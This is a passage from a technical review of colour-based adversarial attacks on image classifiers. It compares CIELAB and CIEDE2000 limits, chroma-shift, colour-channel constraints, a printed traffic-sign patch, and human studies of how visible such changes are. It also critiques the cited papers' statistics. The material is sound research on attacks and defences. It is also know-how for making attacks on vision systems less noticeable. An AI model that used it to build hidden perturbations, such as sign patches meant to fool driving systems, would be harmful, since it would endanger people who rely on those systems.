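An attack that uses CIEDE2000 as its limit needs careful code and usually hundreds of steps. Some researchers use simpler limits instead. They measure Euclidean distance in CIELAB, or they keep the image's lightness fixed and change only its colour.

### One step in CIELAB

Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, chose CIELAB distance because it allows an attack almost as simple as the fast gradient sign method. Their Color-Aware attack gives every pixel the same limit, α. If δᵢ is the change to pixel i, written as its changes in L*, a* and b*, then

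‖δᵢ‖ = √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²) ≤ α

The attack minimizes a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer. For small changes, the loss changes by approximately

g₁·δ₁ + g₂·δ₂ + … + gₙ·δₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the three CIELAB coordinates of pixel i. Since each pixel has its own limit, the attack can minimize each product separately. A product of two vectors is lowest when they point in opposite directions, and it falls further as δᵢ gets longer. The best step therefore uses the whole limit:

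δᵢ = −α gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖

Bassett and colleagues write a plus sign here, but minimizing the loss requires a minus. With α = 2 and a gradient of (3, 0, −4), which has length 5, the step is (−1.2, 0, 1.6). The pixel becomes slightly darker and yellower. If a pixel's gradient is zero, the attack does not change that pixel. The attack then converts the image back to RGB.

The attack can repeat this step, but ten steps of length α could move a pixel by 10α. Limiting the total change requires a projection, which in CIELAB only means shortening a pixel's change to the limit whenever it is longer.

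The extra computing time is small. Ten iterations took 1.81 seconds on a processor, compared with 1.71 seconds for the gradient sign method, an increase of 5.8%. On a graphics card the increase was 20.7%. Both attacks fooled Inception v3 on all 100 test photographs, using 5 iterations to produce any wrong label and 10 to produce the label "coffee mug".

The evidence on visibility is weaker because Bassett and colleagues did not test people. They used NIMA, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a picture's quality, and measured how much each attack changed the predicted rating. Two versions of a photograph can get the same rating and still look different side by side. In their example of a tank, they describe the Color-Aware changes as easily detectable. The update moves nearly every pixel by the full α, including pixels in a plain sky, which helps explain why the changes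 are visible. A variant that also weights the limit by edges did better.

### Where ΔE76 and CIEDE2000 disagree

Bassett and colleagues illustrate CIELAB distance with three crosses on a pure blue background. Each cross differs from the background by 0.2 (51 levels) in one RGB channel, so all three are equally far from it in RGB. Bassett and colleagues report CIELAB distances of 3.04, 17.23 and 76.94. The standard sRGB conversion reproduces the first two but gives about 22 for the third.

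| Change to pure blue (0, 0, 255) | Published ΔE76 | Recalculated ΔE76 | ΔE00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R raised by 51 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 1.56 |
| G raised by 51 | 17.23 | 17.23 | 5.41 |
| B lowered by 51 | 76.94 | 22.0 | 6.51 |

The example holds with the corrected figure, because equal RGB changes still differ by a factor of seven in CIELAB. ΔE76 and CIEDE2000 put the three changes in the same order, but the ΔE76 values are 1.9 to 3.4 times as large as the CIEDE2000 values.

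The size of the disagreement depends on the colour. Sharma and colleagues' test data include seven pairs with a ΔE00 of exactly 1. ΔE76 is between 0.80 and 0.89 for the four pairs near grey, and between 2.06 and 2.92 for the three pairs of saturated blues. A ΔE76 limit of 1 is therefore slightly too loose for greys and two to three times too strict for these blues.

The stricter ΔE76 limit constrains an attacker most in the colours where large RGB changes are hardest to see. In the saturated green (15, 240, 15), a ΔE76 limit of 1 allows the blue channel to rise by about 8 levels, while a ΔE00 limit of 1 allows about 26. On mid-grey, a change of one level in blue measures about 0.6 under both formulas, so the choice of formula makes almost no difference.

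CIELAB was a compromise. Luo writes that it generally did not agree well with the experimental data available in 1976, though it did at least as well as the alternatives. CIELAB distance is still a reasonable limit for photographs with muted colours, or when an attack has to run very quickly. In vivid scenes it is much stricter than necessary, but it errs on the side of smaller changes.

An attacker could recover some of this room without a long search. The CIEDE2000 weights hardly change over a small step, so the attack can calculate them once from the original colour. The limit then becomes an ellipsoid around each pixel's original colour instead of a sphere, and a formula can still give the best step. For the saturated green, a limit of 1 would allow a change of about 1.5 units in lightness, 6 in chroma or 3 in hue. The approximation gets worse as the change grows.

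### Shifting colour between neighbouring pixels

Another approach is to change only colour and leave brightness alone. People notice distortions of brightness more readily than those of colour, which is why image and video compression discards more of the colour information. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to hide an attack. It converts the image to YUV, a format with one channel for brightness (Y) and two for colour (U and V), then moves colour values to different positions in the image while keeping Y unchanged.

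The attack works as follows:

1. Give every pixel a small displacement, such as a quarter of a pixel to the right.
2. Read U and V at the displaced position, blending the nearest four pixels. If U is 0.10 at the pixel and 0.30 at its right-hand neighbour, a quarter-pixel shift gives 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.15.
3. Combine the new U and V with the original Y and convert the result to RGB.
4. Run the classifier, and use the gradient to adjust the displacements.

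A "subpixel" version keeps each displacement below one pixel in each direction by passing it through the tanh function. Neither version limits a colour difference or an Lp norm. Instead, the method relies on pixels only being able to take on colours already present nearby. Shifting pixels within an area of flat colour changes nothing, so the attack does not add coloured noise to a plain wall.

For the same reason, the attack cannot work on a grey image. Aydin and colleagues left out every image with a colourfulness score below 15, which removed 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 97 of the 1,000 photographs from the 2017 competition. The table gives results for the rest. DISTS, like LPIPS, compares images using the features of a neural network, but it is designed to measure both texture and structure. Lower scores are better on both metrics. StAdv is an older attack that moves whole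 pixels, including their brightness.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, any wrong label: success | LPIPS | DISTS | 2017 photographs, chosen label: success | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma-shift, subpixel | 88.8% | 0.006 | 0.019 | 86.8% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Chroma-shift, unrestricted | 98.1% | 0.009 | 0.023 | 96.1% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| StAdv | 97.3% | 0.021 | 0.048 | 98.8% | 0.021 | 0.040 |
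| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.006 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.013 | 0.009 |

The colour-only shift clearly lowers both distances compared with StAdv. The comparison with the Carlini-Wagner attack is much closer, and on CIFAR-10 the subpixel version only ties with it, although the paper's text gives the subpixel DISTS score as 0.009 and its table gives 0.019. The averages cover only successful attacks, so the subpixel average leaves out the 11% to 13% of images where the attack failed, while the Carlini-Wagner average includes every image. If the unrestricted version had failed on all the weakly coloured images, its success rates on the full sets would be about 84% and 87%.

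Aydin and colleagues tested visibility on 77 people. Chroma-shift is a reasonable choice for colourful photographs when the attacker knows the classifier and does not expect anyone to convert the image to greyscale first.

Holding Y constant only approximately holds lightness constant. YUV calculates Y as 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B, using the stored RGB values without first converting them to amounts of light. Pure blue (0, 0, 255) and a dark grey of (29, 29, 29) both have a Y of about 29, but their CIELAB lightness values are 32 and 11. A colour shift at the border between a vivid object and a grey one can therefore change lightness too.

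### The case for keeping noise out of the colour channels

However, *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (2020) tested three RGB attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and found that they mainly changed brightness. The perturbations were about equal in red, green and blue, but in YCbCr, which separates brightness from colour, they fell mostly in the brightness channel. An attack that changes only colour therefore can't use the channel that ordinary attacks change most.

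*The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (2020) reports that a gradient sign perturbation generally failed to fool the classifier once its brightness component was removed. A related attack that held brightness roughly constant produced visible coloured textures. Chroma-shift avoids part of this problem by searching from the start for a perturbation that works through colour, instead of removing brightness from one that depends on it.

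In *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images*, Aksoy and Temizel (2019) reduce the colour noise instead. Their method multiplies the colour parts of a perturbation (U and V) by a factor between 0 and 1, and fades the whole perturbation towards the edges of the image. To compensate for the weaker perturbation, it uses a stronger attack, which puts more noise into brightness (Y). They argue that separate noise in the red, green and blue channels creates "snow" in colours that the scene does not contain.

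The method lowered the L2 norm by 5.88% to 41.27%, or 22% on average. Some of the gain came from the fading, which alone achieved a 26% reduction in the case where the full method achieved 41%. Aksoy and Temizel did not run tests with people, and a lower L2 norm is poor evidence of lower visibility when the method moves noise into the channel where people see it best. The method suits an attacker who wants to remove coloured speckle from an existing attack without rewriting it. The results do not contradict those for chroma-shift, which takes colours from neighbouring pixels and so produces little of this speckle.

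### Limits on a* and b*

CIELAB separates lightness from colour more accurately than YUV does, so an attacker can fix L* and limit the changes to a* and b*. In *Anti-Forgery*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) protect photographs of faces this way. Their perturbation makes face-editing software produce obviously damaged pictures. In each of 500 iterations, the method adjusts a* and b* and clips each change to ±0.05.

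They do not state the unit of the 0.05 limit. Saving the image would erase a change of 0.05 in ordinary CIELAB units. If they rescaled the 255-unit range of each axis to run from 0 to 1, the limit is about 13 units per axis, or a combined distance of 18 when both axes change by the full amount. A viewer could easily see a difference that large between two plain patches.

Wang and colleagues chose these channels partly to help the protection survive processing. After JPEG compression, the protection disrupted 54.1% of edits by one program, compared with 41.3% and 45.2% for two RGB attacks. This is surprising because JPEG usually compresses colour more heavily than brightness. After strong blur, the protection disrupted only 5.8% of edits, and the RGB attacks disrupted none. The researchers judged visibility by structural similarity and signal-to-noise ratio, without a human test.

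*Anti-I2V* extends the idea to software that turns a photograph into a video. It changes a* and b*, converts the image to RGB, alters its coarse patterns, and clips every RGB value to within 16/255 of the original. The colour changes alone give weak protection. In one comparison, the generated faces had an identity score of 0.672 with changes to a* and b* only and 0.582 with RGB changes, where a lower score means better protection. Combining the colour and coarse-pattern changes also gave 0.582, and reduced video quality more than the RGB changes did.

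*Anti-I2V* also tests colour budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, again without stating how the axes are scaled. The identity scores were 0.469, 0.462 and 0.473. Quadrupling the budget made almost no difference, probably because the final RGB limit stayed the same and would have cut back the larger colour changes. In practice, the method uses CIELAB to choose the perturbation and an L∞ norm to limit it. The paper's evidence on visibility comes entirely from automatic measures.

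### A colour limit for a printed patch

In their traffic-sign attack, Ji and colleagues limit the difference between the average colours of the patch and its surroundings. The limit is not strict. The attack adds a penalty of

max(0, ΔE76 − 12)

with a weight of 0.10. A difference of 15 costs only 0.3, which a large enough gain against the classifier can outweigh.

Ji and colleagues chose a limit of 12 as a compromise between stealth and success, but they class differences from 10 to 49 as clearly noticeable, so a patch that meets the limit could still be obvious. They cite Sharma and colleagues for these visibility bands, but that article covers only the mathematics and coding of CIEDE2000 and explicitly excludes tests of human perception. Ji and colleagues leave human tests to future work. Their limit is reasonable as a rough guard against badly mismatched patches, but it doesn't establish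 that drivers will overlook the patches it allows.

### Clipping and rounding after the limit

Saving the image can still alter a change that meets a CIELAB limit. One cause is that CIELAB includes many colours outside the sRGB gamut, the range of colours that sRGB can represent. Converting one of these colours to RGB gives a value below 0 or above 255, which the program has to clip.

Suppose an attack takes the saturated green (15, 240, 15) and lowers a* by 10, leaving L* and b* alone. The new colour needs a negative amount of red light. After clipping and rounding, the pixel is (0, 243, 11), only 1.9 CIELAB units from the original instead of 10. Its lightness has also risen by 0.9, although the attack was meant to change only colour. Saturated pixels are most prone to this because they lie near the edge of the gamut, and they are also the pixels that colour attacks change most before clipping.

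Chroma-shift has the same problem in YUV. If a white pixel takes the U and V values of a pure red neighbour, its RGB values become about 1.7, 0.7 and 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. Clipping the red value to 1 produces pink and lowers Y, the brightness channel that the method is meant to preserve, from 1 to 0.79.

Printers reproduce extreme colours inaccurately, so Ji and colleagues penalize patch values outside a range of about 32 to 223.

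Rounding to 8 bits affects small changes most. On mid-grey (128, 128, 128), raising a* by 1 requires about 1.8 more levels of red and 0.5 fewer of green. Rounding these to +2 and −1 increases the CIELAB distance from 1 to 1.34. Rounding would usually erase a step of 0.2, because the smallest possible change to this grey is about 0.4.

An attack should therefore clip and round the image, convert it back to CIELAB, and measure the distance again. If the distance now exceeds the limit, the attack can shrink the change and repeat these steps. It also has to run the classifier on the final image, since clipping and rounding can undo the misclassification.

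### Costs and faults compared

CIEDE2000 is included for comparison. The accuracy figures for colour pairs are the errors Luo reports for the combined data, which the CIE used to fit CIEDE2000.

| Limit | Cost | Accuracy | Known faults | Visibility tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIEDE2000 | Usually 100 or more steps | Error of 32.6 on colour pairs | Complex code, small jumps, no simple projection | Not by Zhao and colleagues |
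| CIELAB distance (Bassett and colleagues) | 5 to 10 steps, each slightly slower than gradient sign | Error of 56.3 on colour pairs | Too strict for saturated colours; marks smooth areas | No |
| Chroma-shift (Aydin and colleagues) | Up to 1,000 steps | No colour-difference limit | Fails on grey images; Y is not exactly lightness | Yes |
| Less noise in U and V (Aksoy and Temizel) | Repeated runs of an existing attack | Scored by RGB norm | Adds noise to brightness | No |
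| Separate limits on a* and b* (*Anti-Forgery*, *Anti-I2V*) | 500 and 200 steps | Inherits CIELAB's errors | Unclear units; clipping can change lightness | No |
| Average CIELAB distance for a patch (Ji and colleagues) | Training a patch generator | Compares only average colours | Loose threshold; penalty can be outweighed | No |

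## Testing whether larger RGB changes make stronger attacks

The attacks that minimize CIEDE2000 make larger RGB changes than the attacks they are based on. The larger changes help an attacker only if they make the misclassification more likely to persist, for example when someone compresses the image or runs a different classifier on it. Zhao and colleagues tested both cases on adversarial images made to fool Inception v3 with a confidence margin κ of 20 or 40.

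### JPEG compression and fewer colour levels

A defender can process every picture before classifying it to try to remove any perturbation. Zhao and colleagues tested JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds each channel to fewer levels. Raising κ from 20 to 40 made the attacks more robust to both. PerC-C&W was more robust than the Carlini-Wagner attack in every case, and PerC-AL was consistently more robust than DDN. The repeated gradient sign attack was the most robust, but it changes every pixel and visibly lowers the picture's quality. The paper presents these results in graphs without exact rates, so it is hard to judge how large the colour attacks' advantage is.

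Larger changes can help an attack survive bit-depth reduction, which rounds each channel value to the nearest of a few levels. With 4 bits per channel, there are 16 levels, spaced 17 apart. In the saturated green (15, 240, 15), the blue value of 15 rounds to 17. Raising it to 20 has no effect after rounding, because 20 also rounds to 17, but raising it to 30 does, because 30 rounds to 34. A small change survives only if it happens to cross the boundary between two levels. The colour attacks make larger changes to individual values, so rounding should erase fewer of them.

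Zhao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, defending against their own attacks by reducing the bit depth in a perceptual colour space instead of RGB. The rounding would then be coarse in the colours where these attacks hide the largest changes.

### Transfer to three other classifiers

Zhao and colleagues tested transfer by giving the images made for Inception v3 to GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152. They used only the 767 photographs that all four networks originally classified correctly, so any error comes from the perturbation. The table shows their percentages converted to numbers of images.

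| Images that fooled the network, out of 767 | GoogLeNet, κ = 20 | κ = 40 | VGG-16, κ = 20 | κ = 40 | ResNet-152, κ = 20 | κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient sign | 32 | 48 | 43 | 81 | 18 | 32 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 19 | 24 | 23 | 39 | 7 | 13 |
| PerC-C&W | 22 | 36 | 30 | 53 | 9 | 19 |
| DDN | 16 | 24 | 25 | 44 | 9 | 18 |
| PerC-AL | 20 | 33 | 37 | 55 | 9 | 18 |

At κ = 40, the better colour attack fooled GoogLeNet on 4.7% of the images, VGG-16 on 7.2% and ResNet-152 on 2.5%. The better of the two L2 attacks fooled them on 3.1%, 5.7% and 2.4%. The differences are 12, 11 and 1 image, respectively.

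All three gaps could be due to chance. If two equally strong attacks were each tested on their own 767 photographs, a gap as large as GoogLeNet's 36 against 24 would occur about one time in nine, and one as large as VGG-16's 55 against 44 about one time in four. But the attacks were tested on the same photographs, so a proper test would count only those on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. The paper does not give these counts. The GoogLeNet gap would be significant at the usual 5% level if both attacks succeeded on at least 15 of the same photographs, and the VGG-16 gap would be if they shared at least 37. The ResNet-152 gap would not be significant however many they shared.

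Each of the two colour attacks was compared with its RGB counterpart on three networks at two margins, making twelve comparisons in total. The colour attacks did better in ten and tied in two. This consistent direction is more persuasive than any single gap. The comparisons reuse the same photographs, so they are not independent, but they suggest a small real advantage. The errors in the original CIEDE2000 code do not affect these counts.

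The advantage has little practical value at these margins, because even the best colour result fooled VGG-16 on only 55 of 767 images. The repeated gradient sign attack fooled VGG-16 on 81. Chance would produce a lead that large over PerC-AL only about one time in 50, but the gradient sign attack's average C2 was five times as high.

### A comparison at equal visibility

Zhao and colleagues matched the attacks on confidence rather than visibility. At κ = 40, PerC-AL's average C2 was about half of DDN's. If C2 measured visibility reliably, the test would understate PerC-AL's advantage, because PerC-AL could use a much larger margin before its changes became as visible as DDN's. But if C2 underrates the visibility of changes that an attack has optimized to keep C2 low, PerC-AL's images might already be just as visibly altered as DDN's, and its small lead could disappear if the attacks were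 matched on visibility.

An experiment that measures visibility directly could settle this:

1. Run each attack on the same photographs at a range of margins, from κ = 0 to a level where the changes are obvious.
2. Show observers the original beside two copies, one altered and one not, and ask which is altered. For each attack, find the margin at which they choose correctly 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty.
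3. Make a new set of images at those margins, and check with other observers that the attacks are equally visible.
4. Compress these images, reduce their bit depth and give them to classifiers that no attack has used. Count the photographs on which only one attack succeeds.

The colour attack would have a real advantage if it outperformed the other attack at several levels of visibility, not just at 75%. If each attack were tested on different photographs, the experiment would need about 2,400 per attack, three times as many as in the original test, to detect a difference between 4.7% and 3.1% four times out of five. Using the same photographs for both attacks could reduce that number. Observers would need to see only a sample of the photographs.

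Replacing the observers with an automatic measure would be cheaper but would bring back the original problem. Dai and colleagues warn that image quality measures can disagree about adversarial images and that an attacker can optimize against them. PerC-AL optimizes against CIEDE2000, so it would have an advantage if the attacks were matched on C2, as DDN would if they were matched on the L2 norm.

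### Why colour changes may be fragile

JPEG compresses colour more heavily than brightness, partly through chroma subsampling. After converting a picture to YCbCr, it usually keeps a brightness value (Y) for every pixel but only one pair of colour values (Cb and Cr) for each block of four pixels.

Suppose an attack raises the blue value by 15 in two pixels of a saturated green block and lowers it by 15 in the other two. The change is mostly in Cb, which rises or falls by 7.5, while Y changes by only 1.7. Subsampling averages Cb over the block, which cancels its changes, so the decoded image has grey noise of about 1.7 levels instead of blue noise of 15. The same pattern in the green channel changes Y by 8.8, and subsampling does not affect Y.

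Subsampling is therefore most likely to weaken fine colour noise, which CIEDE2000 also gives less weight to in saturated areas. A colour change that covers a whole block survives the averaging, and some programs skip subsampling at high quality settings. The PerC attacks may have held up under JPEG because they change brightness as well as colour and make larger changes overall.

Subsampling removes less of an ordinary attack's perturbation because more of that perturbation is in brightness. In *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, an iterative gradient attack on ResNet-50 produced average distances of 9.09 in Y, 5.98 in Cb and 6.10 in Cr, and the distance was largest in Y for all 5,000 photographs. The conversion formula does not explain this, because independent noise of equal strength in red, green and blue would give Y, Cb and Cr nearly equal shares,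 in the ratio 0.67 to 0.62 to 0.66. The larger share in Y means that the attacks tend to raise or lower all three RGB channels together, which makes a pixel lighter or darker without changing its colour much.

*Perception Matters* (2020) found the same pattern in attacks on detectors of computer-generated faces. Across 5,000 fake faces, the changes clustered at +5.5 and −5.5 levels in Y, and around zero in Cb and Cr.

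These results show where RGB attacks put their changes, but not how much an attack would lose by avoiding brightness. *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* ran a more direct test by keeping only the brightness part of the perturbation at each step. With a budget of 0.005 on a scale of 0 to 1, this raised the success rate against ResNet-50 from 84.1% to 99.0%. But the ordinary attack in this comparison seems to have been weaker than it should have been. At a budget of 0.01 it succeeded on 90.6% of images, yet elsewhere in the paper the same kind of attack reduces ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.0% on the same photographs. The result is therefore good evidence that an attack can succeed by changing only brightness, but weak evidence that this works better than changing all three channels.

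Changing colour alone can also fool a classifier. Chroma-shift worked against ordinary classifiers and against three with adversarial training. Aydin and colleagues report that the unrestricted version fooled those three 73%, 67% and 95% of the time, compared with 66%, 68% and 91% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. These similar rates suggest that adversarial training on RGB attacks made the classifiers neither especially resistant nor especially vulnerable to this colour attack.

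### Greyscale conversion as a defence

Chroma-shift keeps Y the same, so converting its images to greyscale removes the perturbation except for small effects of clipping and rounding. If an attack also changed brightness, that part of its perturbation would remain.

The conversion is expensive because classifiers use colour too. Aydin and colleagues measured the accuracy on unaltered pictures:

| Images | In colour | In greyscale | Loss |
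|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 86.3% | 7.4 points |
| 2017 competition photographs | 92.6% | 79.5% | 13.1 points |

On the competition photographs, the greyscale defence would cause about 13 extra errors per 100 pictures even if nobody attacked, so it is a poor choice when attacks are rare. Retraining the classifier on greyscale pictures would probably recover some of the lost accuracy, and the defence does little harm in tasks where colour hardly matters, such as reading printed text. An attacker who expects the conversion can change brightness instead, and Aydin and colleagues propose combining chroma-shift with limited brightness changes.

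### PerC-AL in recent comparisons

Researchers still use PerC-AL as a baseline, for example among the perceptual attacks in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The most detailed recent results come from Li and colleagues, who ran PerC-AL with its default settings against classifiers of several designs when they tested AdvAD, the diffusion-style RGB attack.

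| White-box success, any wrong label | PerC-AL | Repeated gradient sign | AdvAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Swin-B, a transformer | 95.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network | 10.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| VisionMamba-S, which reads an image as a sequence | 6.5% | 95.7% | 99.7% |

PerC-AL almost completely failed on two of the four classifiers. Neither was hard to fool, since a basic gradient sign attack succeeded against both on more than 95% of images. PerC-AL also sets no upper limit on the size of its changes, so the failure must come from its search or its default settings. Li and colleagues say only that attacks of this type may not find the best solution. Tuning the step sizes for each classifier might fix the problem, but an attacker who uses the published settings cannot rely on PerC-AL.

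PerC-AL did no better against most defences. On classifiers with adversarial training, it succeeded on 99.9% of images for an Inception v3, 46.1% for a ResNet-50, 8.2% for a Swin-B and 7.0% for a ConvNeXt-B. AdvAD reached 98.9%, 79.3%, 60.2% and 62.7% on the same four models. Three methods that clean a picture before classification cut PerC-AL's success on an ordinary ResNet-50 to 25–30%. Minimizing a colour distance does not in itself cause these failures, because Rony and colleagues' ALMA produced adversarial images with small colour distances even against adversarially trained classifiers.

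In the same tests, Li and colleagues compared how well attacks transfer between networks when their RGB changes are nearly equal in size. They made adversarial images for ResNet-50 and tested them on three other networks.

| Attack | Average L2 norm | LPIPS | MobileNet-V2 | Inception v3 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerC-AL | 2.05 | 0.0029 | 22.4% | 23.8% | 17.4% |
| AdvAD with 100 steps | 1.97 | 0.0026 | 23.5% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
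| Repeated gradient sign | 8.17 | 0.0517 | 41.4% | 36.7% | 36.0% |

With 1,000 images, the small gaps between PerC-AL and AdvAD could be due to chance. The gradient sign attack, whose L2 norm was four times as large, transferred far better. In this test, transfer rose with the size of the RGB change, and choosing less noticeable colours gave PerC-AL no clear benefit at a given size. These rates may count images that the second network misclassifies even without an attack, so they are not comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues. In another of the paper's tests, which adds random noise to the input, unattacked images have a "success rate" of 17.3%.

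RGB attacks have also become more competitive. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) describes PerC-AL but does not test it. Its method blends the outputs of ten RGB attacks, choosing the weights to cause errors while keeping structural similarity high. The paper compares this method with the plain Carlini-Wagner attack and AdvAD on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Attack | Success | Success after JPEG | Structural similarity (out of 100) |
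|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.8% | 67.7% | 95.4 |
| AdvAD | 66.8% | 67.2% | 83.1 |
| DASH | 99.8% | 99.8% | 93.2 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack matched AdvAD after compression and scored much better on similarity, although it is years older and limits only the L2 norm. It ran with no confidence margin (κ = 0), which probably explains why JPEG undid about a third of the errors it caused. During training, DASH shifted weight from this attack to others that produce more confident errors. Nafi and colleagues credit that shift for DASH's success against defences, and accept slightly lower similarity. A new colour attack therefore needs to be compared with RGB attacks that also have a large confidence margin.

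## Testing visibility with people

Researchers have to show images to observers to find out whether people would notice the larger RGB changes that colour attacks make, because these comparisons of attack strength don't test that. The result depends on what the researchers ask the observers.

### What each task measures

In a same-or-different task, an observer sees the original next to a second image and says whether the two match. This directly tests whether people can tell an altered image from the original. Some people answer "different" at the slightest doubt and others only when they are sure, so the researcher needs to include pairs of identical images and count how often people call those different.

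In a forced-choice task, the observer sees an altered and an unaltered image and must pick the altered one. An observer who sees no difference still has to guess, and will be right about half the time, so the score depends much less on how cautious the observer is.

The wording of the question also matters. *SemanticAdv* (2019), which describes an attack that edits facial features such as hair colour, showed 77 people an original and an altered portrait for two seconds and asked which looked more reasonable. They chose the edited portrait in 39% of trials, and a portrait from the Carlini-Wagner attack in 30%. This question measures preference, so even a score of 50% would not show that the two images looked the same. Observers might see every change and still choose the altered version half the time.

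Judging one image alone tests only whether it looks suspicious, which is too lenient for a limit intended to make two images indistinguishable.

In recognition tests, like those of Sharif and colleagues, participants identify what a picture shows. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" option, which helps separate recognition from lucky guesses. But an image can be easy to recognize and still look obviously altered.

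### Viewing conditions and controls

Researchers have chosen very different viewing times. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed each image of a pair for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen between them. The blank makes the task partly a test of memory. Without it, altered pixels would flicker when one image replaced the other, making small differences easier to spot. Letting people view both images side by side for as long as they like is a stricter test, and it is more suitable for attacks meant to protect photographs whose owners can study the result.

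Online studies offer little control over the display. A browser that shrinks an image averages neighbouring pixels, which can erase fine noise before anyone sees it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* enlarges every picture to 256 × 256 pixels by repeating pixels, which avoids smoothing. The physical size still depends on the screen.

Studies of colour attacks also need to test participants' colour vision, because asking them about it is not enough. For SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues asked 599 people who had reported normal colour vision to read five plates like those of the Ishihara test, which hides digits in patterns of coloured dots, and 104 failed. Some were probably inattentive rather than colour-blind, since many gave wrong answers for the plates with no digit. Ishihara plates detect red-green deficiencies but not the rarer blue-yellow kind, which matters for attacks that hide noise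 in the blue channel.

Studies that show people one image at a time need clean images as a control. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, people labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images. They flagged 42% of the altered images at an L∞ budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. The paper concludes that 58% of the images at the larger budget pass human inspection. But if people had also flagged 42% of the clean images, they would have been guessing. At the smaller budget they made more mistakes on clean images too, so the drop from 42% to 27.4% understates how much worse they became at telling the two apart.

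A large sample can reveal differences too small to matter. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) asked 598 online workers to pick the realistic image from pairs shown for three seconds. They picked the altered image 47.6% of the time for cAdv, which recolours parts of a picture, and 43.3% for tAdv, which changes textures. The paper reasonably concludes that workers found the images hard to tell apart, but with at least 6,000 judgments per attack, even the gap between 47.6% and the 50% expected from guessing is unlikely to be chance. A small study can miss even an obvious difference and report the result as "not significant".

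Equivalence testing deals with both problems. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would still be negligible, such as 0.2 points on a rating scale. One test then checks whether the true difference is below +0.2, and another checks whether it is above −0.2. The images count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. Both are less likely to succeed with too few observers, so a researcher cannot make an attack seem invisible by running a small study.

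### The chroma-shift study

Aydin and colleagues showed 77 people pairs of images and asked whether the two were the same or different. The image on the left was always one of ten original photographs. The image on the right was the same photograph, a chroma-shifted version, or a version from StAdv, which changes brightness as well as colour. Each person judged 30 pairs, with no time limit.

| Image on the right | Called the same | Called different | z | d′ |
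|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 87.01% | 12.99% | −1.13 | |
| Chroma-shift | 77.53% | 22.47% | −0.76 | 0.37 |
| StAdv | 50.51% | 49.49% | −0.01 | 1.11 |

The last two columns, which are not in the paper, correct for people's readiness to say "different". The sensitivity d′ (pronounced "d prime") comes from a simple yes-no model. Each pair gives the observer an impression of how distorted the right-hand image looks. This impression varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and the average is higher for altered images. The observer says "different" whenever the impression exceeds a fixed cut-off. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is

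d′ = z(share of altered pairs called different) − z(share of identical pairs called different)

where z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. People called 12.99% of the identical pairs different, so the cut-off lies 1.13 standard deviations above the average for those pairs. It lies only 0.76 above the average for chroma-shifted pairs. The averages are therefore 1.13 − 0.76 = 0.37 apart. For StAdv the distance is 1.13 − 0.01, or about 1.1.

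A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell the images apart. In a forced-choice task, an observer would pick the altered image about 60% of the time at a d′ of 0.37 (Chroma-shift) and about 78% of the time at a d′ of 1.11 (StAdv). Chroma-shift was thus much harder to see than StAdv, but not invisible.

The calculation assumes that both bell curves have the same width and that people use one cut-off for every kind of pair. The second assumption is reasonable here, because the pairs came in random order. The calculation also pools the answers of 77 people across ten photographs, as if they all came from a single observer. If people's cut-offs differ, this usually makes d′ too low.

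A different model of the task assumes that the observer forms a separate, noisy impression of each image and says "different" when the two impressions are far enough apart in either direction. Under this model, the same percentages give larger d′ values, about 1.0 for chroma-shift and 2.1 for StAdv. The order of the two attacks stays the same, but the values depend on the model, so comparing them with d′ values from other tasks requires checking which model those tasks use.

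Aydin and colleagues conclude that people could not distinguish most chroma-shifted images from the originals. The 77.53% figure is 9.5 percentage points below 87.01%, the most that a perfect attack could be expected to reach with these observers. The margin of error on this gap would be about 4 points if all the judgments were independent, but the true margin is wider because the same people and photographs appear repeatedly. Ten photographs is also a small sample to generalize from.

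The paper's total is also inconsistent. If 77 people made 30 judgments each, there should be 2,310 judgments, but the paper reports 1,860, which would be the total for 62 people. The reported percentages fit 2,310 better. That total gives 770 pairs of each kind, and 670 out of 770 is 87.01%, while 597 is 77.53%. A total of 1,860 gives 620 pairs of each kind, and no whole number out of 620 produces either percentage. The mistake is therefore probably in the reported total, unless some people judged more pairs of one kind than another.

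The study is good evidence that changing only colour is less visible than changing colour and brightness together. Because it did not include the Carlini-Wagner attack, which roughly tied with chroma-shift on automatic measures, it does not show that chroma-shift is less visible than an ordinary attack that limits the L2 norm.

### Detection at different L∞ budgets

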